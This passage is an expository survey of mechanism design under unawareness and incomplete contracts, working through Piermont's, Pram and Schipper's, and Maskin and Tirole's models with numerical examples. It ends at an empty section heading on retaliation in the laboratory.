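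The expert's rent therefore depends on what she might have known as well as on what she knows. If everyone knew that she could distinguish either all three states or none, there would be no partly informed expert for her to imitate. The contract worth (3, 4/3) would then be possible, and her rent would fall from 1 to 1/3.

At the other extreme, the mechanism lets the expert choose her favourite among the revealed contracts that give the decision maker at least what he could get alone. In the three-state example, she chooses Q in states 1 and 2 and S in state 3. This gives her 7/3 and the decision maker 2, which is what he had at the start, so he gains nothing from her expertise. No individually rational mechanism can give her more, because any contract it selected would also be available to her here. She doesn't need several rounds either, because revealing more only gives her more contracts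 to choose from.

The two mechanisms lead to the same contract for the investor and the broker. In the three-state example, however, they let the designer choose between (8/3, 2) and (2, 7/3), and she might base that choice on fairness.

A decision maker who wants more than he gets from the myopic rule must either risk some waste, as the investor does by starting with α, or give up one of the other two properties. For anyone who cares about efficiency, this is a stronger reason than caution to use the myopic rule.

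A cautious decision maker left to himself may also break ties the wrong way. Suppose he can express two contracts, worth (1, 0) and (1, 1), with his payoff listed first, and the expert could reveal a third, worth (3, ½). If he starts with (1, 1), she will refuse to switch to the third. If he starts with (1, 0), she will agree, and he will get 3. Piermont showed in 2023 that the decision maker's best robust plan settles ties against the expert. But if she has nothing to reveal, the parties are left with (1, 0), although (1, 1) would be just as good for him and better for her. The designer therefore has to enforce the tie-breaking rule as well as the standing contract.

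### Commitment and renegotiation

The decision maker needs some power to commit, but perhaps no more than ordinary contract law gives him. He signs a contract, and after each revelation the parties replace it if both agree. Piermont calls this "a plausible level of commitment given a modern legal system". But the investor must sign before the broker explains anything, and the broker must be able to enforce the contract. An adviser who isn't a party to the agreement usually can't enforce it, so the politician's adviser is in a weaker position than the broker.

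Renegotiation often undermines mechanisms, because the parties may later agree to drop an outcome that the mechanism relied on as a threat. The investor who starts with α has this problem. If the broker stays silent, both would rather buy β, and the investor has known about β all along, so they can switch to it. A broker who foresees this will stay silent and collect 2 instead of accepting the contract worth (5, 1).

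The myopic procedure avoids this weakness. As Piermont notes, it is renegotiation-proof if the decision maker breaks ties sensibly. It ends in a contract that is Pareto optimal among everything revealed, so the parties would not both agree to replace it.

Real negotiations may still divide the gains differently, and the right to make proposals can be worth as much to the expert as the right to reject them. In the formal procedure, the decision maker makes every proposal and a rejection ends the process. If the expert could make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer after revealing all three states, she could ask for the contract worth (2, 7/3). The decision maker would have no reason to refuse, because this contract leaves him no worse off than using P in every state.

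Piermont has changed the expert's role in the procedure between versions. In the 2023 version, the expert made the final choice from all the contracts the decision maker had proposed. In the March 2024 draft, she instead accepted or rejected each proposal as it came. Piermont's author page on RePEc, an economics bibliographic database, dates the latest revision to July 2025, under the title *Iterated Revelation: How to Incentivize Experts to Reveal Novel Actions*. In the abstract under that title, the decision maker adds actions to a shortlist in each round, and the expert chooses from it once she has nothing new to reveal. Myopic strategies, called "greedy" in this abstract, still determine the most that a decision maker can get from any efficient mechanism.

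If the decision maker is myopic, the three arrangements lead to the same payoffs, because each of his proposals is at least as good for the expert as the one before and she gains nothing by going back to an earlier one. The arrangements differ when she misjudges him. Suppose the investor has proposed β and, after the broker's explanation, proposes the contract worth (5, 1) while hinting at something better if the broker says more. Under the rules of March 2024, a broker who accepts and is then disappointed gets 1. With a shortlist, the broker can still choose β and get 2.

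## When each party knows of something the other does not

Iterated revelation rewards an expert who knows everything the decision maker knows and more. Two firms planning a joint project are seldom in that position, because each has usually thought of something the other has missed. Such parties also stand to gain the most from pooling what they know. But Piermont shows that when neither party's type includes the other's, there may be no mechanism that is both incentive compatible and Pareto optimal. Pram and Schipper obtain efficient outcomes in this situation by letting the parties pay each other and by requiring honesty to be best only against possibilities that a party can anticipate.

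### Two hidden options

Piermont's counterexample has a single state, so a contract is just an action. There are three actions, whose payoffs have nothing to do with the investor's three assets:

| Action | Decision maker's payoff | Expert's payoff | Who knows of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 0 | Both |
| β | 1 | 2 | Only the decision maker |
| γ | 2 | 1 | Only the expert |

Piermont keeps the names "decision maker" and "expert", although here neither party is more aware than the other. Each party has thought of the action that the other would like best.

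If both reveal what they know, a Pareto-optimal mechanism has to choose β or γ, since both parties prefer either of these to α.

- If it chooses β, the decision maker gets 1. Had he kept quiet about β, the mechanism would have had only α and γ to choose from. It would have chosen γ, and he would have got 2.
- If it chooses γ, the expert gets 1. Had she kept quiet about γ, the mechanism would have chosen β, and she would have got 2.

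So one of the parties always has a reason to hide an option. The argument does not use individual rationality. It also does not depend on what the parties could write by combining their ideas, because the three actions on the list cannot be combined.

Tossing a coin doesn't help. If the mechanism chooses β with probability *p* and γ otherwise, the decision maker gets 2 − *p* and the expert gets 1 + *p*. Each can get 2 by hiding an option, so together they would need 4, but their payoffs add up to only 3. More rounds don't help either, because the decision maker can keep acting as if he had never heard of β until the procedure ends.

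Piermont explains the failure in terms of awareness rents. When only the expert has something to reveal, the designer can reward her by moving to a Pareto-optimal contract she prefers. But when both parties have something to reveal, any move towards the contract one party prefers takes something away from the other.

The result also depends on requiring honesty to be best whatever the other party's type is. Suppose the mechanism tosses a fair coin between β and γ when both parties speak, and the decision maker thinks the expert knows of γ with probability *q*. He expects (1 − *q*) + 1.5*q* = 1 + *q*/2 from revealing β and 2*q* from hiding it, so he reveals it if *q* is at most ⅔. A decision maker who has never conceived of γ and doesn't suspect that the expert has anything to add behaves as if *q* were zero, so he reveals β.

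### Report, pool, elaborate

In the second-price auction discussed earlier, a bidder gained 1 by keeping quiet and nothing by telling a rival what would make the object worth 3 to her. A single round of bids cannot solve this problem, since a bid is only a number and the rival learns nothing from it until it is too late to revise her own. Pram and Schipper therefore let the agents revise their reports, in what they call a *dynamic direct elaboration mechanism*:

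1. Each agent reports a type, at whatever level of awareness the agent chooses to show.
2. A mediator combines the reports and announces the pooled awareness to everyone.
3. Each agent reports again. The new report has to cover everything announced and agree with the agent's earlier figures, and it may add things the agent held back before.
4. The mediator and the agents repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes a report. The mediator then chooses the outcome with the largest total reported value.

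In the two-contractor example, the announcement raises the first contractor's bid from 64 to 80, as before. The second contractor, who bid 67, adds 19 for item *a*, for a total of 86. If everybody is honest, the procedure needs at most three stages: one to report, one to elaborate and one to confirm that nobody has anything to add.

### The payments

Write *t* for the final reports, ℓ for the pooled awareness level and *f*(*t*) for the outcome. Pram and Schipper's payment to agent *i* is

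*pᵢ* = Σ *vⱼ*(*f*(*t*), *tⱼ*) + *yᵢ*(*t₋ᵢ*) + *aᵢ*,

where the sum runs over all the other agents and *t₋ᵢ* stands for their reports.

The first two terms are an ordinary Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, of which the second-price auction is a special case. The sum pays agent *i* as much as the outcome is worth to everyone else. Since *i* also values the outcome directly, *i* wants the mediator to maximise the total value to all agents. The term *yᵢ* can be any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports and the pooled awareness level. In the Clarke version, it is minus the largest total value the others could have had if the mediator had ignored *i*'s wishes, so each agent pays for the loss its wishes impose on the others.

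The third term, *aᵢ*, is a reward for awareness. If a single agent is the first to report the full pooled awareness, that agent receives *mᵢ*(ℓ) and the others share the cost equally. If several agents report it first, or if it emerges only when the mediator combines the reports, nobody gets a reward. The two contractors therefore get none, since neither listed all three items at the start.

To define the reward, let *Tᵢ*(*t*) be agent *i*'s payoff, before any reward, when everyone honestly reports the types *t*. Let *Hᵢ*(*t′*, *tᵢ*) be the payoff of the same agent, whose true type is still *tᵢ*, when the final reports are *t′*. The reward is zero at the lowest awareness level, and at any higher level it is

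*mᵢ*(ℓ) = max { *mᵢ*(ℓ′) + *Hᵢ*(*t′*, *tᵢ*) − *Tᵢ*(*t*), 0 }.

The maximum runs over every lower level ℓ′, every set of reports *t′* at that level and every set of types *t* at level ℓ. The reward equals the most the agent could have gained by pretending to be less aware, including any reward available at the lower level.

In the second-price auction, suppose each bidder has only one possible value at each awareness level. The aware bidder gives up a gain of 1 by speaking, so the reward for speaking is 1. The rival then wins and pays 2 under the ordinary rule plus 1 for the reward, so her net gain is zero. The bidder who spoke gets 1, the same as by staying silent, and the object goes to the person who values it most.

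### Why hiding doesn't pay

Honesty is a conditionally dominant strategy in this mechanism, meaning that it is best at every stage as far as the agent can then anticipate. Consider an agent who is deciding what to report:

- Misstating a value without hiding any awareness cannot help, for the usual VCG reason. The agent's payoff is the total value of the outcome plus amounts that the misstatement doesn't affect, and honest figures lead the mediator to the largest total.
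- If nobody else has reported as much as the agent knows, honesty earns the reward *mᵢ*(ℓ). By construction, this is at least as much as the agent could gain by hiding something.
- If another agent is reporting the same awareness at that very stage, hiding doesn't keep it from the mediator. It only makes the other agent the sole first revealer, whose reward the silent agent then has to help pay.
- If somebody has already reported everything the agent knows, the agent has to cover it in the next report and has nothing left to hide.

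Conditional dominance leaves out the case in which somebody else knows more. It also tests honesty only at points an honest agent could reach, so it doesn't cover what someone should do after hiding something at the first stage.

A simpler reward might seem more natural. VCG payments charge people for their effect on others, so the designer could pay the first revealer whatever the revelation adds to total value. Pram and Schipper show that this fails. Suppose one agent values an object at 3 and knows of a contingency that would raise another's value from 0 to 2. If the first agent stays silent, the second bids 0 and the first gets the object for nothing, a gain of 3. If the first agent speaks, the price rises to 2 and the gain falls to 1. The object goes to the same person either way, so the revelation adds nothing to total value and earns no reward. The first agent needs a payment of 2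 to be willing to speak, which is the agent's own loss. (In Pram and Schipper's draft of April 2025, the introduction still describes the reward as reflecting the possible effect on social welfare, but the formula is already the one given here.)

The silence does no harm in this example because the first agent should have the object anyway, but the mediator cannot know that in advance. If the contingency had raised the other agent's value to 4, the same silence would have led to the wrong agent getting the object.

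### A theorem that seems to forbid this

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, studied agents whose values depend on one another's information. They found that an efficient, incentive-compatible mechanism exists only if the effect of an agent's information on that agent's own payoff is suitably related to its effect on social welfare. When the information has several dimensions, this *congruence condition* holds only in exceptional cases, such as when values are private. This is true even though they required honesty to be best only on average, given each agent's beliefs.

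Suppose two people want a field. The first values it at *x*, which may be 5 or 6, and also knows a number *b*, which may be 0 or 4. The second values it at 3 + *b* but doesn't know *b*. The first should therefore get the field if *b* is 0, and the second if *b* is 4.

Each report by the first person leads to either getting the field at some price or giving it up for some compensation. All reports that win the field must carry the same price, or the first person would always make the cheapest one. Likewise, all reports that give it up must bring the same compensation. The first person therefore prefers the field if *x* is more than the sum of the price and the compensation, regardless of *b*. Someone with *x* = 5 will report both values of *b* honestly only if indifferent, which requires the sum to be exactly 5. For someone with *x* = 6, the sum must be exactly 6, so no mechanism can work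 for both.

If the information has only one dimension, the condition becomes a monotonicity requirement. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999) say in the working paper that preceded the article that this requirement can hold generically. Much of the more positive work on auctions, including Chung and Ely (2019), assumes that each bidder's type is one-dimensional.

The theorem does not apply to Pram and Schipper's model because values there depend on one another only through awareness, which agents can hide but not invent. In the example of the field, suppose that *b* = 4 reflects a contingency, such as a planned road, that the first person can mention only if aware of it. Someone who has never thought of the road cannot claim the compensation for mentioning it, so the designer can give the field away when nobody mentions the road and pay 6 when the first person does. Someone who knows about the road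 then does at least as well by mentioning it as by staying silent.

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, avoided the impossibility in another way. Earlier work had implicitly assumed that agents cannot observe their payoffs from the outcome. If they can, the designer can postpone the payments until everyone has seen what the outcome is worth to them. In the example of the field, the mechanism could pay the first person whatever the field turns out to be worth to the second. The first person would then receive 7 for giving up the field if *b* is 4 but only 3 if *b* is 0, and so reports *b* honestly despite being able to overstate or understate it.

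However, this solution depends on the second person honestly reporting what the field turned out to be worth. The mechanism uses that report to set someone else's payment, so the second person gains nothing by reporting accurately. As Pram and Schipper point out, honesty is an equilibrium in Mezzetti's mechanism but not a dominant strategy. Pram and Schipper's own mechanism uses its second round of reports to choose the outcome, so those reports must be collected before the outcome occurs.

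### Who pays for awareness

The rewards for awareness cancel out, since the other agents pay whatever the first revealer receives. A version of the mechanism can therefore balance its budget under the same condition as an ordinary VCG mechanism, applied at each awareness level. The largest total value has to split into parts, one for each agent, none of which depends on that agent's own type:

Σ *vᵢ*(*f*(*t*), *tᵢ*) = Σ *gᵢ*(*t₋ᵢ*).

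This condition is hard to satisfy, so Pram and Schipper turn to the weaker requirement that the mechanism never pay out more than it collects. They prove that the Clarke version always meets this requirement, and conclude that unforeseen contingencies do not necessarily excuse budget overruns.

The contractors' example shows how little this guarantee may be worth. Suppose a buyer values the project at 100. The first contractor should do the work at a cost of 80, and the Clarke version charges the buyer 80. But the mechanism keeps the 80 and pays the contractor nothing, so no contractor would agree to it. This happens because *yᵢ* compares the outcome with what would be best if the contractor's preferences were ignored. The others would then have the contractor do the work for free, so the mechanism counts no benefit to them from the contractor doing it. The problem is unrelated to unawareness.

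A more sensible comparison is with what the others could achieve if the contractor were absent. Pram and Schipper use this variant in an example with two firms and a buyer. Design *x* is worth 5 to the buyer, and design *x′* is worth 10. Firm 1 knows of both, and could make *x* for 3 and *x′* for 7. Firm 2 and the buyer know only of *x*, which firm 2 could make for 4. After learning of *x′*, firm 2 finds that it could make this design for 6. Efficiency therefore requires firm 2 to make *x′*, for a total value of 10 − 6 = 4.

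Under the ordinary part of the payments, firm 2 receives 7, which is what firm 1 would have needed, and the buyer pays only firm 2's cost of 6. So the mechanism runs a deficit of 1. Firm 1 also receives a reward of 5 for mentioning *x′*, to which firm 2 and the buyer contribute 2.5 each. Here are the final payoffs, next to those that would have resulted if firm 1 had kept quiet and made *x* itself:

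| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Buyer | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 hides *x′* | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Firm 1 reveals *x′* | 5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Pram and Schipper are right that the new design doesn't cause the deficit, which is 1 in either case. But the buyer's bill rises from 3 to 8.5, which most people would call an overrun. The revelation raises the total value from 2 to 4, but both the buyer and firm 2 would have been better off if firm 1 had said nothing.

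The reward is so large because it has to cover the worst case. Firm 1 gives up a profit of only 1 by revealing *x′*. But Pram and Schipper assume that the cost of each design could be any whole number up to 10, and with other costs firm 1 could have given up as much as 5. Honesty has to be best for all of these costs, so firm 1 receives 5 whatever it loses. A narrower range of possible costs would make the reward smaller, but if the true costs then fell outside the range, honesty might no longer be best.

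The mechanism also rewards irrelevant remarks. *Supplementary Appendix to "Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness"* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) gives an example in which two bidders may each value an object at 1 or 2. The first bidder, whose value is 1, mentions in the bid that there may or may not be life on Mars. The second, whose value is 2, has never thought about this and doesn't care. The remark still raises the pooled awareness, so the first bidder collects a reward of 1 and the second pays 2 for the object instead of 1.

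A modified mechanism ignores any awareness that changes neither the available outcomes nor anybody's values. The reward for mentioning Mars then falls to zero, so nobody has a reason to flood the mediator with trivia. But Pram and Schipper see a case for rewarding remarks that seem irrelevant, because something that looks pointless to the person who knows it may matter a great deal when combined with what somebody else knows.

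### Joining willingly and losing

The Clarke version's guarantee against losses, described earlier, covers only what an agent can foresee at the start. Suppose a bidder thinks an object is worth 1 to her and knows that it is worth 3 to her rival. She expects to lose the auction and pay nothing, so she is willing to join. The rival then reveals a contingency that raises her value to 4 and leaves his at 3. If he had kept quiet, he could have bought the object for 1 and gained 2, so his reward is 2. She wins the object and pays 3 for it plus 2 for his reward, so her payoff is 4 − 5 = −1.

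(Pram and Schipper's own example also ends at −1, but it contains a slip. Their aware bidder values the object at only 1, so buying it for 1 would have brought no gain, and by their formula the reward should be zero. They arrive at a reward of 2 by using the value of 3 that the bidder would have had without the extra awareness. With the correct reward, the other bidder ends up with a gain of 1.)

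The bidder who paid 5 for an object worth 4 would withdraw if she could. But she committed herself before she knew what might come up, and the mechanism works only if she is held to that commitment. Pram and Schipper compare this to enlisting in an army, which exposes people to experiences they didn't anticipate and has often carried draconian penalties for leaving.

### Buying a complicated project

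These problems matter most in procurement, where sellers often understand a project better than the buyer. Pram and Schipper begin with an example from 1975, when Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, came across work by the Soviet mathematician Pyotr Ufimtsev that made it possible to calculate how visible a surface is to radar. Lockheed used this work to design a stealth aircraft and beat Northrop to a US military contract, in a competition that kept each firm's design secret from the other. Pram and Schipper ask whether the military should instead have shown Lockheed's design to Northrop, which might have built it for less, and compensated Lockheed for the idea.

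Many economists think that buyers of complex projects should negotiate rather than hold auctions, because an auction discourages buyers and sellers from sharing their expertise. In 2024 three American agencies, including the Department of Defense, proposed banning reverse auctions, in which sellers bid the price down, for complex design and construction services. Pram and Schipper propose an auction that includes this communication. After the sellers have pooled and elaborated their reports, the lowest bidder gets the project and receives the second-lowest bid. If one seller was the first to report all the pooled awareness, the buyer pays that seller a reward, whether or not it wins the project.

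With final bids of 80 and 86, the first contractor gets 86 and makes a profit of 6, and neither contractor earns a reward. No honest seller can lose money, even if others raise contingencies it had never thought of, because the winner receives at least its own cost and the losers pay nothing. The budget also balances, because every payment comes from the buyer.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the buyer. If the project were worth only 82 to her, she would lose 4 by paying 86 for it. She may not gain much from the new ideas either. Suppose an aware firm can do a job for 10, and its rival would need 12 with the familiar method but only 7 with one the aware firm could reveal. If each firm has only one possible cost at each awareness level, the aware firm would earn 12 − 10 = 2 by staying silent, so it receives 2 for speaking. The rival then wins at a price of 10, and the buyer pays 12 in total,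 the same as if the aware firm had kept quiet. The cost of the job falls by 3, and the rival keeps the whole saving.

The reward can also grow with the number of awareness levels, because each reward has to exceed the one below it by enough to stop the seller from holding something back. If a seller could make a profit of up to 10 at every level, and might also lose the auction at any of them, its reward is 10 for reporting one level above the lowest, 20 for two levels and 30 for three. A buyer can avoid paying the reward by raising every contingency first, so she has good reason to do her own research.

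Sellers may also hide a flaw because they hope to profit from it later. According to the discussion paper *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies* (2017), a seller who spots a flaw in the buyer's design prefers to win a price-only auction first and then renegotiate, when the buyer can no longer switch sellers. This makes the renegotiation, the production and the design inefficient. In the published version, Herweg and Schmidt (2020) derive a mechanism that gets all sellers to report flaws early and gives the project to the seller with the lowest cost. The buyer can run it as a two-stage auction without knowing what flaws are possible.

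Herweg and Schmidt's problem is easier in one respect, because mentioning a flaw cannot change which seller is cheapest. As Pram and Schipper describe it, fixing a flaw has a known cost that is the same for every seller, and an industry expert can verify it. In Pram and Schipper's model, each seller has its own cost for a new item, such as 16 for one contractor and 29 for the other, so mentioning an item may lose a seller the contract.

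Pram and Schipper also object that Herweg and Schmidt solve the problem for sellers who are all equally aware and then argue that a corresponding mechanism works when their awareness differs. Pram and Schipper think the analysis should check each seller's behaviour against what that seller can anticipate at the time. On the other hand, Herweg and Schmidt's buyer knows that her design may have flaws she cannot describe, which is probably closer to most real buyers' position than complete unawareness. Pram and Schipper also assume that sellers learn their cost for a new item as soon as somebody mentions it, whereas a real contractor might need weeks of surveys to find out.

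### The two hidden options again

The Clarke version can now be applied to Piermont's counterexample, with payoffs in money and one possible payoff type at each awareness level. If both parties reveal what they know, β and γ both have a total value of 3. Suppose the mediator chooses β. The expert gets 2 but pays 1, because the decision maker could otherwise have had γ, which is worth 2 to him instead of 1. The decision maker gets 1 and pays nothing. If the mediator chooses γ, the parties change places, and each still ends up with 1:

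| | Decision maker | Expert | Left with the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reveal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision maker hides β | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert hides γ | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Neither party receives a reward in any of these cases. When both parties speak, neither is the first to report all of the pooled awareness. When only one speaks, that party's reward is zero because revealing an option involves no loss when the alternative is α.

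So each party would still do better by hiding an option, getting 2 instead of 1, and the mechanism fails Piermont's test. It passes Pram and Schipper's test because the decision maker has never thought of γ. As far as he can see, he gets 1 by revealing β and 0 by hiding it, which leaves him with α.

If the decision maker could describe γ as well as β, he would be the first to report all three actions. His reward would be 1, which equals what he loses when β joins γ on the list, so honesty would bring him 2, the same as hiding β. The temptation to hide β therefore affects only someone who expects the other party to come up with something good but cannot say what it is. Negotiators often have such expectations, but Pram and Schipper's model leaves them out.

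The designer could remove this temptation by instead choosing *yᵢ* so that each party always gets half of the total value. Each then gets 1.5 whenever at least one of β and γ is on the list. Neither can gain by hiding an option, whatever the other knows, and the budget balances. These payments belong to the same family of mechanisms, but they require the designer to know what each action is worth to each party once someone names it. Otherwise the parties could understate their values to get larger payments.

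If the values are private, the designer can set *yᵢ* to zero and pay each party what the outcome is worth to the other. Each party's payoff is then the whole total, which is 3 if either option is on the list, so again neither gains by hiding one. But an outsider has to supply the 3 that the mechanism pays out. These payments work whenever revelations only add options, as in Piermont's model, because a longer list cannot lower the largest total. They can fail when a revelation changes the value of existing options. For example, a contractor who mentions unexploded bombs may lower the total value of a project, and with it the contractor's own payoff.

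In the counterexample, money alone is enough to avoid the impossibility if the designer can observe the parties' values or has outside funds. The Clarke version needs neither, but it works only because each party fails to anticipate what the other will reveal. It also leaves the parties with (1, 1) after payments, when they could have had (1, 2) by choosing β and paying nothing.

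## Contracts that name payoffs instead of contingencies

The mechanisms of Piermont and of Pram and Schipper get people to describe what they know, so that a contract can refer to it. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that the parties may not need these descriptions when they sign. A contingency matters to them only through its effect on their payoffs. If they can forecast the possible payoffs, they can agree on those when they sign and, once the state is known, work out which actions produce them.

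Maskin and Tirole criticised the literature that followed Grossman and Hart. In those models, people supposedly cannot describe the future, yet they can calculate what an investment will earn them on average. Maskin and Tirole point out that anyone who can calculate this already knows enough to write a contract about payoffs.

### A part that nobody can describe yet

Suppose a buyer will need a part for a machine that nobody has designed yet. Neither the buyer nor the seller can say what the part will be. But both know that the right part will be worth 260 to the buyer if the seller puts in a lot of effort beforehand and 120 otherwise, and that any other part will be worthless. High effort costs the seller 120 and low effort costs 30, so high effort yields a total gain of 140 and low effort 90. (These figures come from a laboratory experiment discussed below.)

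If the value were certain to be 260, a simple contract would be enough. The seller would later describe a part, and the buyer would either take it for 190 or reject it and pay nothing. The buyer would reject any wrong part, so the seller would describe the right one. Maskin and Tirole give a similar example, in which the price equals the full value and an upfront payment divides the gain.

Here the value depends on effort. The same contract would still encourage high effort, because the buyer would reject a part worth only 120, but rejecting it would waste a part worth having. A price that depends on the part's value avoids this waste. Suppose the price is 190 if the part is worth 260, and 85 if it is worth 120. The seller then earns 190 − 120 = 70 from high effort and 85 − 30 = 55 from low effort, and so chooses high effort. This contract, which Maskin and Tirole call a *number-based contract*,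 still doesn't describe the part. It lists the possible payoffs of "option 1", "option 2" and so on, and specifies which option the parties will carry out and at what price. The parties link the numbers to physical actions later, when one of them can say that option 1 is a titanium bracket.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The parties sign the number-based contract, along with rules for sending messages later.
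2. The seller chooses how much effort to put in.
3. Both parties learn the state, including which parts the seller can make and what each is worth. A court can check whether a part is feasible, but not what it is worth to anyone.
4. The parties send messages about the payoffs and the key.
5. They carry out the action that the contract prescribes for those messages.

The difficulty is in the messages. A buyer who gets a part worth 260 would like to report 120 and pay 85.

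### Making the messages truthful

Maskin and Tirole adapt a method by Moore and Repullo (1988) that lets one party challenge the other's report. In a simple version, the buyer announces a value, and the seller either accepts the corresponding price or challenges the announcement. A challenged buyer immediately pays a fine of 250 and is then offered the part for 5 more than the announced value. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the price and the buyer's fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade, and the seller also pays a fine of 250.

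| True value | Announced value | What follows | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff before effort costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 260 | No challenge | 70 | 190 |
| 260 | 120 | Challenge; buyer accepts at 125 | −115 | 375 |
| 120 | 120 | No challenge | 35 | 85 |
| 120 | 120 | Challenge; buyer rejects at 125 | −250 | −250 |

A buyer who lied accepts the counter-offer because the part is worth more than 125, while a truthful buyer rejects it because the part is worth less. So the seller gains by challenging if the buyer lied, and loses otherwise. A buyer who foresees this tells the truth, and nobody pays a fine.

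In Maskin and Tirole's general version, one party announces the feasible actions, both parties' payoffs and the key. The other can challenge any of these:

- To show that the list of actions is wrong, the challenger names a feasible action that is missing or an infeasible one that is included, and a court checks.
- To show that the announcer has misstated their own payoff, the challenger offers them a choice between the action and a sum of money slightly different from its claimed value. Someone who claims that a part is worth 120 should prefer 125 in cash. Choosing the part exposes the lie.
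- If the announcer has misstated the challenger's payoff, the challenger can correct it. The announcer may then put the challenger to the same test.

The parties rarely have to describe every feasible action, which could be very hard. Maskin and Tirole add an opening stage in which one party proposes a single action and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full procedure. Since both know how the full procedure would end, the first party proposes something close to that outcome and the second accepts.

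### When indescribability costs nothing

Maskin and Tirole showed in their *irrelevance theorem* that messages can give the parties the same payoffs as a contract written by people who could describe every state and action in advance. The contract must be Pareto optimal, and the parties must be able to commit not to renegotiate it. It must also be possible to fine the parties to some extent and to describe a fallback, such as not trading, that both like less than the contract.

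The most important condition is that the contract be *welfare-neutral*. If two states offer the parties the same possible payoffs, apart from the names of the actions and the scale on which we measure utility, the contract must treat both states alike. Once the state is known, the parties' incentives depend only on payoffs, so no system of messages can separate two states with the same payoffs.

Maskin and Tirole illustrate this with a worker who makes a widget. Hard work makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Hard work also always turns the widget blue, while shirking turns it red. Nobody cares about the colour, but a contract can remove all the risk from the worker's pay by paying for a blue widget. If the parties didn't foresee the colours, they can't use messages to learn the colour, because for a given quality everyone has the same incentives whether the widget is red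 or blue. The worker's pay then has to depend on quality, which is partly a matter of luck.

Insurance can fail for a related reason. Suppose one of two people will suffer a loss and the other will make an equal gain, and each is equally likely to be the one who gains. One available action cancels the gain and the loss, and another doubles both. In advance, both people would choose to cancel. Afterwards, the one who lost wants to cancel and the one who gained wants to double. If the contract couldn't describe the actions, a mechanism can use only the fact that the two people prefer different ones. It can choose a particular person's preferred action with some fixed probability, but that person wants to cancel after a loss and double after a gain. On average, the gain and loss are therefore cancelled only half the time.

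Maskin and Tirole show that requiring welfare-neutrality does not make the best available contract any worse if two conditions hold. The relative value of money to the two parties must be the same in any two states with equivalent payoffs, which fails in the insurance example. The difference between such states must also carry no information about earlier effort, which fails in the widget example. Virtually all the models of incomplete contracts they knew of met both conditions. Under the assumptions of those models, then, the difficulty of describing the future could not explain why contracts are incomplete.

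### Renegotiation and complexity

The argument is much weaker if the parties can renegotiate. Suppose the buyer rejects the right part, worth 260, at the agreed price of 190. Leaving it unsold would waste 260, so the parties bargain again. If they split the value equally, the buyer pays only 130, so the buyer gains by rejecting the original price. A part worth 120 would likewise sell for 60. The seller now expects 130 − 120 = 10 from high effort and 60 − 30 = 30 from low effort, so the seller chooses low effort.

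Renegotiation also undermines the fines. If a failed challenge requires the parties to pay a third party, they would rather cancel the contract and share the money. The party who lied may then gain by making a justified challenge fail.

Segal (1999) and Hart and Moore (1999) used renegotiation to explain why contracts are incomplete. In their models, as Maskin and Tirole describe them, only one good turns out to be relevant, and the values and costs of the others don't depend on the state. In some such environments, the best possible contract achieves no more than no contract.

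A small example shows why the number of goods matters. Suppose the seller can spend 40 to reduce the cost of making the relevant good by 60. A contract to deliver that good at a fixed price would let the seller keep the whole saving. If the contract names the wrong good, the parties renegotiate and the seller keeps only half of the saving, or 30. With *n* equally likely goods, a contract that names one of them gives the seller an expected saving of

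60/*n* + 30(1 − 1/*n*) = 30 + 30/*n*.

With two goods this is 45, so the investment is worthwhile. It falls to 33 with ten goods, which is too little to justify the investment, and approaches the 30 the seller would get with no contract as the number of goods grows. The parties could identify the right good afterwards by sending messages, but this relies on penalties that they may renegotiate.

Maskin and Tirole reply that nobody has explained why rational people can't commit not to renegotiate. Irrevocable trusts already exist. The parties could register their contract publicly and send their messages before an arbitrator. They could also agree that whoever produces evidence of a second contract collects a large penalty from the other, so that each would be tempted to betray any secret deal. Oliver Hart objected that they could still get around the first contract by trading through a middleman.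 Maskin and Tirole answer that the contract could ban such trades, with the ban applying only after someone has departed from the expected play.

In their other reply, they allow renegotiation but assume that the parties dislike risk. A party whose challenge fails enters a gamble with the other party instead of paying a third party. For example, a coin toss might decide which of them pays the other a million. If the other party doesn't mind risk, the gamble is worth nothing to them, so they have no reason to make a justified challenge fail. The challenger dreads the gamble, and so won't challenge without good reason. If both dislike risk, the gamble can be adjusted so that it is still worth exactly nothing to the other party. The parties might pay to cancel the gamble after a false challenge, but if the stakes are high enough, the challenger still ends up worse off than if they hadn't challenged.

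Maskin and Tirole prove that, with such penalties, efficient contracts exist even in Segal's model if payments are unlimited. This is a good answer to the claim that complexity and renegotiation must prevent rational parties from writing efficient contracts. It is less convincing as an account of what real firms could do, since only enormous gambles deter people who dislike risk slightly, and few could pay if they lost. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that small penalties would be enough, but don't prove it. They also acknowledge that renegotiation is widespread in practice, and that indescribability is more likely to matter when the parties can't use wasteful outcomes as threats.

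### A little doubt about the state

The challenge procedure also requires each party to know the state and to know that the other knows it. Aghion, Fudenberg, Holden, Kunimoto and Tercieux (2012) showed that such mechanisms can perform badly without this common knowledge, even if their doubt is very slight.

Suppose the buyer always knows whether the part is worth 260 or 120, but the seller's inspection gives the wrong answer only one time in a hundred. The inspection indicates 260, and the buyer announces 120. If buyers always told the truth, the seller would have to conclude that the inspection was wrong. An honest buyer would reject the counter-offer at 125 and leave the seller with a fine of 250, so the seller doesn't challenge. But then a buyer whose part is worth 260 can also announce 120 without being challenged, so always telling the truth is no longer an equilibrium.

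In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism in the laboratory, both with perfect information and with a little uncertainty about the good's value. A substantial number of buyers lied even with perfect information, and the uncertainty made lying more common. In a 2014 draft, *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, the researchers attribute the lying under perfect information to participants' doubts about whether their trading partners would behave rationally.

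### Retaliation in the laboratory

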